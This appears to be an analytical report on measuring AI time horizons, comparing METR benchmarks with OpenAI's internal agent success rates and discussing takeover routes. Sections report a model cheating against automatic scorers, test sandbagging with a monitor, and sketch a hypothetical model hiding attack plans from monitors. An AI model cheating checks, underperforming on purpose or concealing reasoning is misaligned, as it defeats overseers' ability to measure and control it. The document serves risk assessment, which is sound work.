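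The type of task mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Both are part of AI research at one company, so a horizon for AI research would average over differences like this, much as the headline horizon averages over domains.

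Long runs by agents often depended on people too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from March to October may not match how much the models improved. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work, which would make progress look slower than it was. But they may also have learned which jobs agents do well, which would make progress look faster.

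The two measures also differ in whose time they use. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates are for research in a company whose staff may already know the code. If they do, the same job would count as longer on METR's scale. A task at work can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, such as a vague request or an idea that was never going to work.

If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, for example, agents would have completed about 58% of the possible tasks in the shorter group and 44% in the longer one. The 50% horizon for possible tasks would be about 4 hours instead of 2 hours 13 minutes, and the 80% horizon about 44 minutes instead of 16. These corrections are large, but a 40-hour horizon would still be about ten times the corrected 50% horizon.

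### Work that needs judgment

METR's own update two days later supports the same conclusion. The tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added include designing evaluations and making philosophical arguments. Models did poorly on these tasks, where feedback is slow or unclear.

Models are improving at these tasks, though. According to Newsroom America, METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and it isn't obvious how long a human would take to design an evaluation. The headline horizon could therefore overstate progress in judgment for years without anyone being able to measure by how much.

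### Naam's critique and the replies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most sweeping case that the headline trend overstates ability. Naam compares projected 80% horizons with OpenAI's published success rates and with similar data in Google's Gemini 4 Argon model card. Projections for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The forecasts in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too long by the same comparison.

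Naam's projections convert a model's ECI score into the horizon METR would be expected to find, so they are not METR measurements. For the best models on 1 September 2026, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. But with METR's usual slope, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 130 hours, more than three times the working week that new models reportedly manage.

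Another objection to the much larger ratios for September is that Anthropic may be far ahead. If the best model were Anthropic's, its projected horizon would tell us little about agents at OpenAI or Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they compare each company's results with projections for the same models. Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can make the same comparison for its models.

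Critics also suggested to Naam that some of the tasks were impossible. This matters most at high reliability, because if a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent's 80% horizon would be close to zero. METR looks for faulty tasks in its own suite, and when it dropped seven problematic ones, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

These objections reduce the gap but probably don't remove it. The calculation from OpenAI's success rates used neither the ECI nor an 80% horizon but still gave an 18-fold gap, or tenfold if a fifth of the tasks were impossible. Differences in how well people knew the work could account for some of the rest. The headline horizon probably overstates how much unsupervised research AI can do at these companies, by a factor of several and perhaps more than ten.

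Naam's claim about growth has weaker support. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. At 50%, by the rough calculation above, it doubled about every five months from March to October, not far from METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. If the horizon for real research work stayed at a tenth of the headline horizon and both doubled every 3.6 months, it would trail the headline by about a year.

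If a headline horizon is too long, forecasts based on it will predict that AI will automate research too early. This is much less of a problem for a finding of low risk. METR deliberately treated its benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. If a model with a 20-hour horizon on tidy tasks can manage only two hours of messy work, the case that it can't take over is stronger. It would be dangerous to rely on a headline horizon that understates what a model can do.

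### How the headline can understate the danger

A model's dangerous abilities in another domain may be more advanced than its software abilities. In its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published the same month as METR's report, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology, which brought extra safeguards, but not in AI self-improvement. METR's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes concerned self-improvement and was not meant to measure capability in biology. Someone who read it as a measure of overall danger would have missed the domain that OpenAI was more worried about.

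The time horizon for hacking could also exceed the headline figure, since Claude Mythos Preview did much better on cyber tests than the trend predicted. AI has already beaten expert debaters at persuasion, but there is no persuasion horizon to compare with the one for software. The headline figure also wouldn't change if a model got much better at hiding its actions, which matters most for sabotage because sabotage depends heavily on concealment.

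Too small a token budget can make a measured horizon too short. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found that it improved only modestly beyond 5 million. Newer models use large budgets better, and on AISI's cyber tasks a larger budget lengthened the best horizon about sevenfold. METR's check was reasonable for the model it tested, but the result doesn't apply to later models.

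The scaffold also affects the measured horizon. METR's preliminary estimate of the model's horizon was less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own. METR doubts that another scaffold would have changed its conclusions. Still, the threefold difference is a reason for caution, because the scaffold is software outside the model that a company or an attacker can keep improving after the evaluation.

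METR counts cheating as failure, which is right for measuring useful work. It found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had clearly cheated in 14 of 385 attempts at the longer tasks. Counting those attempts as successes would have raised the model's horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. The cheating is itself evidence about danger, because a system that can get around an automatic scorer may also get around other controls.

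A model might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell it was being tested. METR used an AI monitor and human reviewers to check 81 records of the model's work, including its reasoning, and found no sign of sandbagging. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would miss some real ones, and a model that hid its reasoning well might go undetected.

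The headline series is also limited to public models, while a takeover could begin with a model that a company uses only internally. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model 60 days ahead of the public ones has a horizon about 46% longer. METR's projection allowed for this lead, but someone reading the latest point on the chart would have to add it themselves.

### Two models with the same headline

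Two imaginary models, A and B, both have a headline horizon of 16 hours. A is better at ordinary programming and B is better at hacking, and these differences cancel out in the suite. B can also do much more reasoning without writing it down, which the suite doesn't measure separately.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline horizon | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Cyber horizon | 4 hours | 40 hours |
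| Horizon for unwritten reasoning | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Chance of completing a 20-hour network attack | 20% | 65% |
| Chance of working out a 30-minute plan without writing it down | 15% | 65% |
| Chance of doing both | 3% | 42% |

The chances come from METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, and the last row assumes the two successes are independent. B is about 14 times as likely as A to plan and carry out the attack without leaving a written plan for a monitor to read. Real models may not differ this much, because hacking and programming overlap and both probably depend partly on general ability. But METR couldn't distinguish these two models by their headline horizons, however precisely it measured them.

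Two models with the same headline horizon can also differ in reliability. A 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of about seven hours if β is 1.2, but only 39 minutes if β is 0.3. The first model would be much more dangerous where a system gets only one chance to act. The second would more often succeed at tasks much longer than 16 hours, so it might be more dangerous where a system can keep trying.

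### What a fuller report would contain

A fuller report could keep the headline figure as a summary, but it would also give a separate horizon for each domain that matters to some route, and name the route. The table shows how much of this METR and OpenAI provided for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the two documents discussed above.

| Domain | Routes that need it | Reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
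| Software and machine learning | AI research, sabotage | 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% and about 30 minutes at 80%, with up to 32 million tokens |
| Hacking | survival outside the developer's control, seizing power | tasks in METR's suite, but no separate horizon |
| Unwritten reasoning | all kinds of takeover, through concealment | no horizon |
| Biology | seizing power by force | "High" on OpenAI's scale, no horizon |
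| Persuasion | seizing power, gradual disempowerment | not part of METR's assessment |

Each horizon should be reported at more than one level of reliability. METR already gives 80% horizons, but they are not independent of its 50% figures. In the METR note on the method's limits, one of the method's main developers recommends fitting a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks, but METR's suite had too few when the note appeared.

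The report should also state the token budget, and preferably show how the horizon changes as the budget grows. If the horizon is still rising at the largest budget tested, the reported figure is a lower limit. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots that show how well the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty, particularly when a suite is new or has gained longer tasks. For office work and persuasion, the report should give success rates or measured effects instead of horizons.

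Safeguards should be assessed separately, since AISI measures what models can do without them. Filters that stop a criminal from getting help with an attack may do little against a misaligned system that already runs inside the company. For that threat, it is useful to report a horizon alongside an estimate of how often monitors would catch the system. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes plans for this, including work on measuring how effective automated monitoring is.

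Finally, success rates from real work would show how far the benchmark figures overstate ability. Most of this data is available only to the developers. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of whether AI is speeding up AI development, and OpenAI's own success rates by task length are a good model for other companies. They would be more useful if OpenAI also estimated how many of the tasks were impossible.

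### What it would cost

Creating tasks and timing humans on them are the main expense. METR's developers wrote that both were so expensive that they did only enough work to get a sound overall trend, which left too little data to analyse smaller groups of tasks. Most of the longest tasks still lack human timings, and METR says its limited capacity can delay or prevent the measurement of a new model.

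Suppose a report covers five domains with 40 tasks each, and three people complete every task. If the tasks take ten hours on average, timing them requires 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three working years, and would cost $600,000 at $100 an hour. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, 250 researchers would use $600,000 worth in one day. A large AI company could easily afford to time the tasks, but the cost would be a heavy burden for a non-profit.

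Timing people on week-long tasks would take four times as much work, or 24,000 hours, not counting failed attempts or the time spent designing and checking the tasks. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the tasks would have to lengthen at about the same rate. Soon only a few of them could have proper human timings, so the horizons for fast-growing domains would rest mainly on estimates of how long the tasks take people, whatever the budget.

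METR could divide its existing tasks among several domains with almost no extra work, but the results would be rough. Its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. With a fifth of the tasks, they would be about √5 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, or nearly a factor of five in each direction. That is too imprecise to compare two similar models, but precise enough to detect a 40-fold gap between domains.

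Hacking and unwritten reasoning justify this effort because they already have workable methods and bear directly on takeover. Better timings for driving would hardly change anyone's view of that risk. Managing human helpers deserves a first attempt because it may determine when AI systems can get physical work done without robots. Some improvements don't require timing anyone. AISI could publish 50% cyber horizons alongside its 80% ones, and METR could show its software horizons at the token budgets AISI uses, so readers could compare the two directly.
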